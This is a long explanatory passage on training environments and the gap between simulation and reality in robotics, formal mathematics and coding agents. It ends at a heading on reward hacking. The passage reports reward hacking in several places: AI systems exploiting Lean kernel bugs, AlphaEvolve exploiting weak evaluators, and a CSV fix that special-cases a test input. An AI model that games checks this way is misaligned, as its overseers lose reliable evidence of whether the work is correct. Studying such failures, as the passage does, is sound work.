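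Contact is the harder problem for robots that handle things. When someone pushes a box on a table with slowly increasing force, friction holds it in place until it suddenly slides, so a small error in the force can change whether the box moves. Five fingertips on a jar can each stick, slip, roll or let go, which makes 1,024 combinations, each with different equations. According to *Fifty Failures a Day*, a 1991 result showed that solving the contact problem exactly is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. Simulators therefore use shortcuts. Aljalbout and colleagues list contacts at single points, simplified friction, and springs in place of hard surfaces. They note that these can produce unstable grasps and forces that do not exist.

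Some errors come from the robot itself. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a real motor may deliver less force than a simulated one when the robot needs it most. Motors respond late, gears have play, and parts wear. Real camera images have glare and lens distortion that the simulated images lack. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that no perfect simulator of a robot exists, but argue that transfer can succeed without one if the policy tolerates the differences.

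### From evolved robots to Rubik's Cube

The problem's name comes from robotics. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey used artificial evolution to produce neural networks that steered a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, around obstacles and towards light. They then loaded the networks into a real Khepera. Its behaviour matched the simulation well when the simulator included about as much random noise as the real sensors and motors, and less well when the simulator had more or less noise than that.

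In 2017 a team at OpenAI took the use of randomness much further by training a network to locate objects using simulated images with wildly varied textures, lights and camera angles, few of which looked realistic. According to *Fifty Failures a Day*, the network could then locate real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. This method, called domain randomisation, trains a policy in many versions of the simulator in the hope that the real world will resemble one more version.

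In 2018 OpenAI used randomisation to teach a human-like robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with zero without randomisation. The following year the hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube, while an ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The training program used about 13,000 years of simulated practice and automatically widened the random ranges as the policy improved. The hand completed the hardest scrambles in only 20 per cent of attempts. Practice was almost unlimited by then, so the remaining obstacles were the limits of the hardware and the difference between the simulated cube and the real one.

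### Three remedies and their assumptions

**System identification** means measuring the real system and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Engineers might weigh each part of a robot arm, time the delay in its motors, and adjust the friction until simulated movements agree with recorded ones. This assumes that the simulator's equations have the right form and that the measured values won't change. If the simulator models a towel as rigid, no friction coefficient will make it fold properly. *Fifty Failures a Day* also reports that a customer's calibration failed after the coating on a sensor's lens changed.

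Engineers can train a small network on real data to correct a simulator's equations where they are wrong. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zürich ran the leg motors of a four-legged robot for four minutes and recorded more than a million samples. They trained a network to imitate how the motors responded and put it inside the simulator. According to the same essay, a policy trained in that simulator got the real robot up from a fall on its first attempt. It may be unnecessary to measure everything this carefully. Aljalbout and colleagues cite research in which models that were accurate near high-reward behaviour produced better control than models that were equally accurate everywhere.

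**Domain randomisation** trains a policy on many versions of the simulator, so the real system's exact settings need not be known. Training draws settings ξ, such as friction, mass and delay, from a chosen range and maximises the average of J_ξ(π), the reward that policy π earns under those settings. A trick that works only at one value of friction earns little on average, so exploiting the simulator's errors becomes less rewarding. But if every version lets fingers sink into objects, the policy can still exploit that. The method assumes that the real system lies within the range, or close enough to it, and that one policy can work across the whole range. A wide range may produce an overly cautious policy that does nothing especially well. Some policies reduce this problem by inferring the current settings from recent movements and adapting to them.

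**Fine-tuning** continues training on the real system. It needs a first policy that is safe to run and good enough to produce informative attempts, a way to measure reward outside the simulator, and the freedom to run many trials. A robotics laboratory usually has that freedom, but the operators of a fusion reactor or a particle detector have far less. The simulator can help even when its best policy fails on the real robot. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes using the simulator to learn how to explore, for instance how to reach and move an object, and then learning the task itself from real attempts. The paper proves that this can reduce the number of real trials exponentially for a class of problems with a simple hidden structure. The proof depends on that structure, but the paper also tests the idea on a real robot.

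None of these remedies works for every error. *Physical AI* divides the reality gap into wrong dynamics, wrong observations, training that does not cover the situations the robot meets, and a wrong definition of success. As an example of the last, a simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would fall out of a real fixture, and modeling friction more accurately would not fix that error.

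### How well transfer works in 2025 and 2026

Walking now transfers well from simulation to real robots. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a first walking policy for a four-legged robot in under five minutes on two graphics processors, then trained it further on simulated rough ground. The real robot walked on grass and concrete and recovered from being kicked, with no real-world training. Results for handling objects were more varied. A robot arm picked up a small block in 12 out of 12 trials, and another policy turned a larger block to the right position in 85.7 per cent of 35 trials. But a robot hand that had to keep rotating a cube completed a median of only 3.5 rotations before failing, with a range of 1 to 27 across ten runs. The cube often got wedged between the fingers and the palm, and sometimes the cheap hardware flexed enough for two fingers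 to lock together.

Much recent work on handling objects uses imitation instead of trial and error. A scripted program with access to the exact position of every object performs the task in simulation, and a neural network learns to copy it from camera images. The simulation lemma still applies, because it covers any policy, however it was trained.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy that learned from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with varied rooms, objects, lighting, friction and cameras. It succeeded in 79.2 per cent of real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2 per cent for a leading model that had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. It opened doors in only 2 of 9 trials, although hardware faults affected that test. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), where humanoid robots walk and handle objects, 100 simulated demonstrations per task gave a success rate of 43.3 per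 cent, compared with 46.7 per cent for 100 real ones. Using 800 simulated demonstrations raised the rate to 66.7 per cent. Data from an inaccurate simulator can therefore train a robot better than real data if the simulator can supply much more of it.

Other tasks remain difficult. *AffordSim* (2026) tested five kinds of policy on a real robot arm after training them entirely in simulation. The best policy had an average success rate of 25 per cent, with up to 40 per cent for placing objects, 30 for pouring and 10 for hanging a mug on a rack. The policies ranked in the same order as in simulation, so the simulator was still useful for comparing them.

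In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that simulated success was a poor guide to real success. Their robot takes over a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside during surgery, from a surgeon's hand. Before the images reach the policy, software blacks out everything except the instrument. The policy grasped the retractor in 94 per cent of simulated trials and 90 per cent of 50 real trials on a model abdomen. Without this step, simulated success fell only to 88 per cent, but real success fell to 22 per cent. Across the eight versions of the policy they compared, the correlation between simulated and real success works out at about 0.29.

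The choice of vision network mattered similarly in *FetchMan* (2026), where a humanoid robot walks to an object and picks it up. The final policy succeeded in 73.3 per cent of real trials. Using a different vision network reduced success from 67 to 42 per cent in simulation, and to zero on the real robot. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared ordinary domain randomisation with a method in which a large pretrained model helps choose the random ranges.

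| Task and method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Retractor, background removed (Wang and colleagues) | 94% | 90% |
| Retractor, background left in (Wang and colleagues) | 88% | 22% |
| Pick and place, ordinary randomisation (*DexSim2Real*) | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Pick and place, guided method (*DexSim2Real*) | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Stacking, ordinary randomisation (*DexSim2Real*) | 88.5% | 58.3% |
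| Stacking, guided method (*DexSim2Real*) | 93.1% | 85.7% |

Success rates here also depend on how success is defined. Grasping the retractor is not enough if the tissue slips back and the surgeon loses exposure. The best policy preserved exposure in 78 per cent of real trials. Without demonstrations of recovering from small errors, the robot preserved it in only 34 per cent, though it still grasped the retractor in 78 per cent.

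Small numbers of trials also leave much doubt about how reliable a robot is. A robot that succeeds in all 12 of its trials could still have a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A warehouse robot that works 95 per cent of the time and handles 1,000 items a day will fail 50 times a day. *Fifty Failures a Day* says that customers want a success rate of 99.9 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot meets that standard would take about 3,000 real trials without a failure.

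Even untrusted simulators can reduce the number of real tests needed. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses several simulators to place a mathematical bet on each real result before it arrives. Only the real results count as evidence, so the stated range for the robot's performance remains valid however bad the simulators are. With good simulators, the bets succeed sooner and the range is narrower. In the paper's experiments, the range was about 52 per cent narrower than with existing methods, and about 32 per cent narrower when there were at most 30 real trials.

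### When a simulator goes out of date

A simulator that matches its system today may not match it next year. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that fits a simulator to past data and uses it to choose a policy for many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. Later, something the company cannot observe directly, such as customer demand, begins to change. The company can keep the old policy, update the simulator from everyday results, continually try other actions, or run a planned experiment on some units for a fixed period.

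Parikh and colleagues prove that if the simulator is correct and nothing has changed, no way of collecting real-world data can earn more on average than the policy that is best in the simulator. Trying other policies in the real world therefore has no expected benefit and risks a loss.

Everyday results can also hide a change. If a shop orders ten sandwiches and sells all ten, it learns that demand was at least ten, but not whether it could have sold fifteen. The simulator may keep predicting that fifteen would be too many. Updating it every night won't correct this pessimistic error, because the policy avoids larger orders and so never produces data about them.

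The loss from a simulator's errors can grow with the square of time. In the paper's example, option A always pays the same, while option B starts out worse but improves by a fixed amount each day that the company chooses A. Suppose B improves by one cent a day and catches up with A on day 100. A company that never tries B will be about $100 behind the best possible plan 200 days after that, and about $400 behind 400 days after day 100. Updating the simulator from A's results doesn't help, because those results never change.

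Passive data are sometimes enough. If sales at the current order sizes show how demand has shifted overall, the company can work out the best new order without testing it. A planned experiment can help when everyday data don't determine the best action, or when the system keeps changing and the updates lag behind. But the experiment will lose money on average if nothing has changed, because the company must sometimes take an action that would then be worse. Suppose each such action would cost at least $20, and the company wants a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. By the paper's formula, the average loss if there was no change would be at least $20 × (0.80 − 0.05) = $15.

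Parikh and colleagues tested these strategies on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. When overstocking was cheap, no strategy improved on the old policy by more than a few per cent. When it was expensive and a hidden rise in demand affected many machines, planned experiments had a median gain of 72 per cent over the old policy. The medians were 51 per cent for passive updating and 50 and 35 per cent for two methods of continuous exploration. One of the exploration methods did best when demand changed very slowly.

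The difference was much larger when demand had not changed. With expensive mistakes, experiments usually cost about 2 per cent of the old policy's earnings, while one exploration method earned 16 to 30 per cent less than the old policy and the other 87 to 96 per cent less. A planned experiment is therefore the better choice when mistakes are expensive and the system may not have changed, because the company can limit its cost in advance. These percentages may not carry over to a real business, because they come from a single simulated one and the theory assumes that the original simulator matched the past exactly. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and for estimating its cost, but when mistakes were expensive and change was widespread, using it to choose which machines and orders to test worked no better than choosing at random.

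## Mathematics: proof checkers as perfect environments

Formal mathematics has no sim-to-real gap. A proof assistant, like a chess program, applies the rules that define its domain, so a proof that a program finds in training is a real proof.

### A proof as an episode

Leonardo de Moura started Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the results below, in 2013. In slides for a talk, he describes theorem proving in Lean as an interactive game with a "game board" (de Moura, 2025). The board is the state of the environment, which lists the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving each one. An action is a tactic, a short command that Lean runs on the current state.

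The theorem below says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The symbol ∧ means "and".

```lean
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  simp [h]
```

The last two lines are the proof, and they make up one complete episode.

| Action | What remains to prove afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | For all statements P and Q, if P ∧ Q then Q ∧ P |
| `intro P Q h` | Q ∧ P, given the fact h that P ∧ Q |
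| `simp [h]` | Nothing |

The first tactic picks two arbitrary statements and names the assumption h. The second uses h to simplify the goal until nothing is left to prove. If the learner had tried `exact h`, which offers h itself as the proof, Lean would have returned an error, because h has P and Q in the other order. The learner could then have tried something else from the same state.

Tactics are programs and may contain mistakes, so a finished proof has to pass a separate check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes Lean as having two layers. A large elaborator expands the tactics into a complete proof in a minimal logical language, and a small kernel checks that proof step by step and accepts or rejects it.

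Small programs can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel, according to de Moura's account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a bug report. Their September release notes, Lean (2026), list three more such bugs, which AI systems had found by deliberately attacking the kernel.

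A bug like this makes reward hacking possible in reinforcement learning, since a trick that proves anything in a few steps would score higher than a genuine proof. The usual protection is to check the proof with several kernels written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once, according to the notes on the July fix (Lean, 2026).

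### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof brought AlphaZero's method to Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it worked.

Its neural network, with 3 billion parameters, first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Then, before starting trial and error, it learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that people have written in Lean.

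**Translation.** Mathematics has no standard opening position as chess does, so AlphaProof needed a supply of statements to work on. A Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students, it got only 60 per cent right. These errors did less harm than they would have in an answer key, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

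AlphaProof's network looks at the current state of the proof, proposes tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs the tactics, and the search puts more effort into the promising branches. A tactic can split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs, whereas a chess player needs only one good move, so the search favours the subgoal that looks hardest.

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. Suppose the program proves the theorem above by using one tactic to reach the goal Q ∧ P, a second to split it into Q and P, and one more to prove each part. The proof takes four tactics, but the return is −3 because only one of the last two counts. This rule encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

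**Training.** A scheduler assigned statements to AlphaProof and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The scheduler favoured statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, and allowed more search on those where recent attempts had failed. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The translation that produced the problems took about 100,000.

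For a hard problem, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then trained on these variants before trying the original problem again.

| Compute per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | University-level Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
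| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 360,000 times as much compute as the first. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry because Mathlib lacked some of the definitions needed to state the questions.

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Several required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof disproved as many of the wrong ones as it could. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, taking two to three days on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Lean's kernel had accepted AlphaProof's three proofs before two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave them full marks.

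AI has since gone well past that landmark. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language, and Harmonic reached the same level with Aristotle, a system that used Lean, according to the timeline kept by Lean's developers. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving research problems that had been open for decades.

### Scoring constructions

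Some problems require an object instead of a proof, so a short program can score each attempt. In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model edits a program that builds the object, an evaluator runs the program and returns a score, and the best programs go into an archive for further editing.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can check this by comparing 175,528 pairs of balls, which takes almost no time. The score can also guide the search by measuring how close a failed arrangement is to working, whereas a kernel only accepts or rejects. But the evaluator cannot show that 594 is impossible, which would take a proof.

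The evaluator also has to be exact. Terence Tao and three co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it exploited weak evaluators, such as ones that checked only at sample points whether a function was positive. AlphaEvolve leaves its language model unchanged during the search, while TTT-Discover, a successor from early 2026, also trains the model on its scores, much as AlphaProof trained on variants.

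### Grading ordinary proofs

Developers can also skip the formal language and have a second model grade proofs written in English. For example, to build DeepSeekMath-V2, released in late 2025, DeepSeek trained a grader on proofs that experts had marked and added a check on whether the grader's reported faults were real. It then used the grades to reward a model that writes proofs.

This needs no translation and works in areas that Mathlib does not cover. The drawback is that the grader is itself a neural network, of the kind DeepSeek had avoided in its R1 work. A policy may learn to write proofs that only look right, and the grader has more trouble distinguishing these from correct proofs as the proofs get harder.

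### What AI proved in 2026, and who checked it

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The Jacobian counterexample followed in July. People checked it by calculation, and the proof checker Isabelle also verified it.

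In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, all generated by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a computer-checked version in Lean.

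A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that broke its central argument, and the other two depended on it. The company revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

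On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read, and Alpöge published no conventional paper with the full argument.

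The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. They ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Another checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

The part people had to check was much shorter. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, well before anybody had a proof. The statement fits on one line, and Alpöge did not write it. A tool called comparator confirmed that his library proves exactly that statement. Anyone who trusts the checkers therefore needs to examine only that line and the definitions it uses.

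On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

### How much does exact checking explain?

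A common explanation for all this is that computers can check mathematical proofs. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives this as a large part of the reason AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in any other science. A proof checker was clearly essential for the Riemann proof, because nobody could have accepted 17 million lines without one.

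But Lean had been available for about a decade before AI did much with it. The environment was nearly as perfect in 2016 as in 2026, but in between, language models learned enough mathematics to propose sensible steps and enough Lean to write them down. Buzzard had planned to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that AI then did it in 11 days.

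AlphaProof's results also vary by subject. With the most compute, it solved 75.7 per cent of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent in combinatorics. The checker is equally exact in all three, so the difference must come from something else. One likely reason is a shortage of good combinatorics problems to train on, since the translator was also much worse in that subject and got only a third of its test problems right.

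A model can evidently find a difficult proof without a proof assistant checking each step. The 2025 Olympiad comes closest to a direct comparison, since systems with and without Lean both reached gold. DeepMind had used Lean in 2024 but had switched to ordinary language by then. The unit distance proof went to human readers for checking, and more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release have no formal check.

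This doesn't show that exact rewards were unimportant in training those models. OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but it has not published the training method. The rewards may have come from Lean, answer keys, graders or some mixture. To separate their effects, a laboratory would have to train the same model with and without a proof assistant and compare the two on new problems. Until one publishes such a test, it is reasonable to think that exact checking helped a great deal, but we can't say exactly how much.

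Human guidance varied a lot between these results. Most of the October manuscripts came from one fixed procedure. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He steered it towards particular approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He said Claude had far outpaced him by the end. Nobody has reported a run without an expert choosing the direction, so it is hard to say how far Claude would have got without one.

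General knowledge of the literature seems to explain part of the success. One of the October results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that its proof uses many things people had already toyed with but never combined. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof of the full hypothesis struck him, at first glance, as completely different.

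### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel can't detect when a formal statement differs from what its author meant, and small translation errors are easy to make. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The harmless-looking claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false, because the left side is 1 when n = 0.

Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a translator writes "let n be an even prime greater than 2", no such number exists, so a program can prove any conclusion about n and collect the full reward without doing any real mathematics. Hubert and colleagues found both false statements and contradictory assumptions in a public benchmark. Translation is hard even for experts, whose first attempts at one combinatorics problem from the 2024 Olympiad failed for a whole day.

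A similar question came up over a much larger result after OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a written paper and a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem by a different argument from the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Readers who use the paper to understand the Lean proof may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

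Xataka lists four questions that Buzzard has proposed for any proof described as verified in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs a person who understands the subject. Many experts could check a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can check 80 million training statements that way, and even 4,000 research problems would take a great deal of expert time.

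### Questions and definitions

The kernel checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving. It accepts the two-line proof about P and Q just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It can check even less about a definition, because a definition is neither true nor false, and Lean will accept a useless one as long as it is well formed.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge this limit. AlphaProof worked on competition problems with a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new concepts. They leave open how to give an AI system a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful.

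Training on theorems can still reward new concepts indirectly, if some theorems can't be proved without them. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A system that trains only on hard theorems might therefore invent useful definitions. It is not yet known whether Claude did so. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports the Fields medallist James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof.

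Developers can also bring in human judgement directly. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The definitions had to fit together across the whole library, which is harder than proving each theorem separately. Axiom at first relied on one of its Lean experts to teach the agents taste. Its chief executive told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that the agents later picked it up on their own.

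The origin of the questions in OpenAI's October release is less clear. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed those itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the model did pose them, something other than a proof checker must have determined which ones were worth the compute.

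## Programming and AI research: exact execution, incomplete tests, costly runs

A computer can run a program in training just as it will later run for a customer, so programming has the same exact outcomes that make mathematics easy to practise. But most software projects have no formal statement of what the program should do. Lean checks a proof for every case its theorem covers, whereas an ordinary software test checks the program's output for one input.

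### A coding environment, step by step

Suppose a user complains that a program exports the city "Lima, Peru" into two columns of a spreadsheet. The program writes CSV files, in which a comma marks the start of a new column, so the comma in the city's name splits it. AI Engineer's *RL environments & simulators*, a guide for developers, uses a repair to CSV export to show how an environment can end up posing an easier task than its designers intended. One episode might go like this:

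1. The training system starts a container, an isolated set of files and installed software that behaves like a separate computer. It holds the project's repository (its files and their history) as it stood just before a human programmer fixed the bug.
2. The agent receives the user's complaint as its first observation.
3. The agent issues commands to search the files, edit them or run the program. The container executes each command, and the output is the next observation.
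4. When the agent stops, a verifier runs the test that the human programmer wrote for the fix, along with the project's older tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. The training system deletes the container and starts the next attempt from a fresh copy.

In CSV, quotation marks around an entry show that a comma belongs to it. The new test therefore checks that "Lima, Peru" comes out in quotation marks. One attempt contains this function:

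```python
def field(text):
    if "," in text:
        return '"' + text + '"'
    return text
```

It passes but is wrong, because CSV also requires a program to double any quotation mark inside a quoted entry. A shop that sells `6" pipe, steel` needs `"6"" pipe, steel"` in its file. This function writes `"6" pipe, steel"`, and a spreadsheet may read the entry as ending after the 6.

| What the program does | Lima, Peru (in the test) | 6" pipe, steel (not in the test) | Reward |
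|---|---|---|---|
| Adds quotation marks and doubles those inside | Right | Right | 1 |
| Only adds quotation marks | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Adds quotation marks only if the text is exactly "Lima, Peru" | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Changes nothing | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The computer executes all four programs exactly as written. The second contains an ordinary mistake and the third is a reward hack, but both receive the same reward as the correct program, so training makes all three more likely. Another test would catch these two errors, but no list of tests can cover every possible input, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to type just ten keyboard characters. A formal proof could cover them all if somebody first wrote the requirement in a formal language.

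A correct program can also fail its tests. AI Engineer gives the example of a test that checks for the names of internal functions in the human's solution, which another correct solution need not use.

### Building environments by the thousand

Sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, hold a huge supply of completed fixes. Many come with a report of the problem, a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and tests. The hard part is getting an old project to run again with the right version of every library it depends on.

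AI agents now do much of this work. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes an agent that adapts a basic container to a particular repository, for at most ten pull requests per repository. For the rest, the system runs the tests in the most similar existing container and discards any pull request whose tests fail. To train the Chinese model GLM-5, its developers built more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, according to *GLM-5* (2026). *DockSmith* (2026) reports more than 30,000, from over 15,000 repositories.

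These collections make large-scale RL on software engineering more practical, but they still require a lot of storage and set-up. If one container takes 2 gigabytes, 30,000 take 60 terabytes. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate containers by giving each task an isolated workspace on a shared system. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict test results instead of running the code.

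Practice at building environments also seems to help with other programming. When DockSmith's developers added records of this work to a model's training, the model's score rose by up to 3.37 percentage points on tests that need a lot of interaction with a computer. The gain is modest, but it measures the effect of this one addition, which a leading model's overall score can't do.

Setting up software was still a bottleneck in November 2026. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested agents on 54 software projects and research packages. Its specialised system got 43.5 of them running on average, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code, the general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

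### Would anyone use the code?

SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI software engineering, uses real issue reports and the tests that came with the human fixes. Its scores have long been hard to interpret. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports that a manual audit cut the success rate of GPT-4, an early model, from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent. OpenAI helped produce a cleaner set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, but later warned that models had increasingly seen its tasks during training.

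METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked whether maintainers, who decide what goes into a piece of software, would accept AI-written code that passes automatic tests. The Decoder reported that four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. METR also had them judge human-written contributions, to allow for inconsistency in their decisions. According to daily.dev, a site for programmers, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some rejected contributions were badly written, while others broke unrelated code or failed to do the main job.

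The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so today's would probably do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't see the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But the result does show that the share of agents' code that passes tests can be about twice the share that maintainers would accept.

One remedy is to turn reviewers' demands into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this for requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility with existing software. It finds that many repairs that pass the functional tests violate these requirements. Some requirements are hard to turn into tests. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), which generates coding benchmarks automatically, acknowledges that running code can't show how easy it will be to maintain.

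Even a maintainer's approval doesn't guarantee that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes that were meant to make programs faster and that maintainers had merged, or added to the project. Only 18 of 30 delivered the promised gain, and nine had no significant benefit or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they were no evidence of an improvement. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization* (2025) found that projects merged 57 per cent of agents' performance changes and 65 per cent of humans'. Hasty approval may be one reason ineffective changes get through, since half of the merged agent changes were accepted within about two minutes, which leaves hardly any time to measure a speed-up.

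### Users, traffic and hardware

A program's speed depends on the processor, the data and what else is running, not just on the program's logic. A change that speeds up a search through 100 records may slow down a search through 10 million, yet about a third of the performance tests in *Merged, Not Measured* used a toy workload. Engineers can replay recorded traffic on a copy of a service, but the recording won't contain the requests that users would have made if the service had responded differently.

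A container is even less able to compute whether people like a change. Suppose an agent redesigns an online shop's checkout page to try to raise the share of visitors who buy from 5 to 5.25 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase, with the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the shop needs to show each version to about 120,000 visitors. At 10,000 visitors a day across both versions, one trial takes 24 days.

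Software for a printer, a car or a medical pump controls a physical machine. Its developers can simulate the machine, but the simulation will have the same kinds of errors as other physical simulators, and an agent could write code that depends on a sensor behaving more regularly than the real one does.

### Reward hacking

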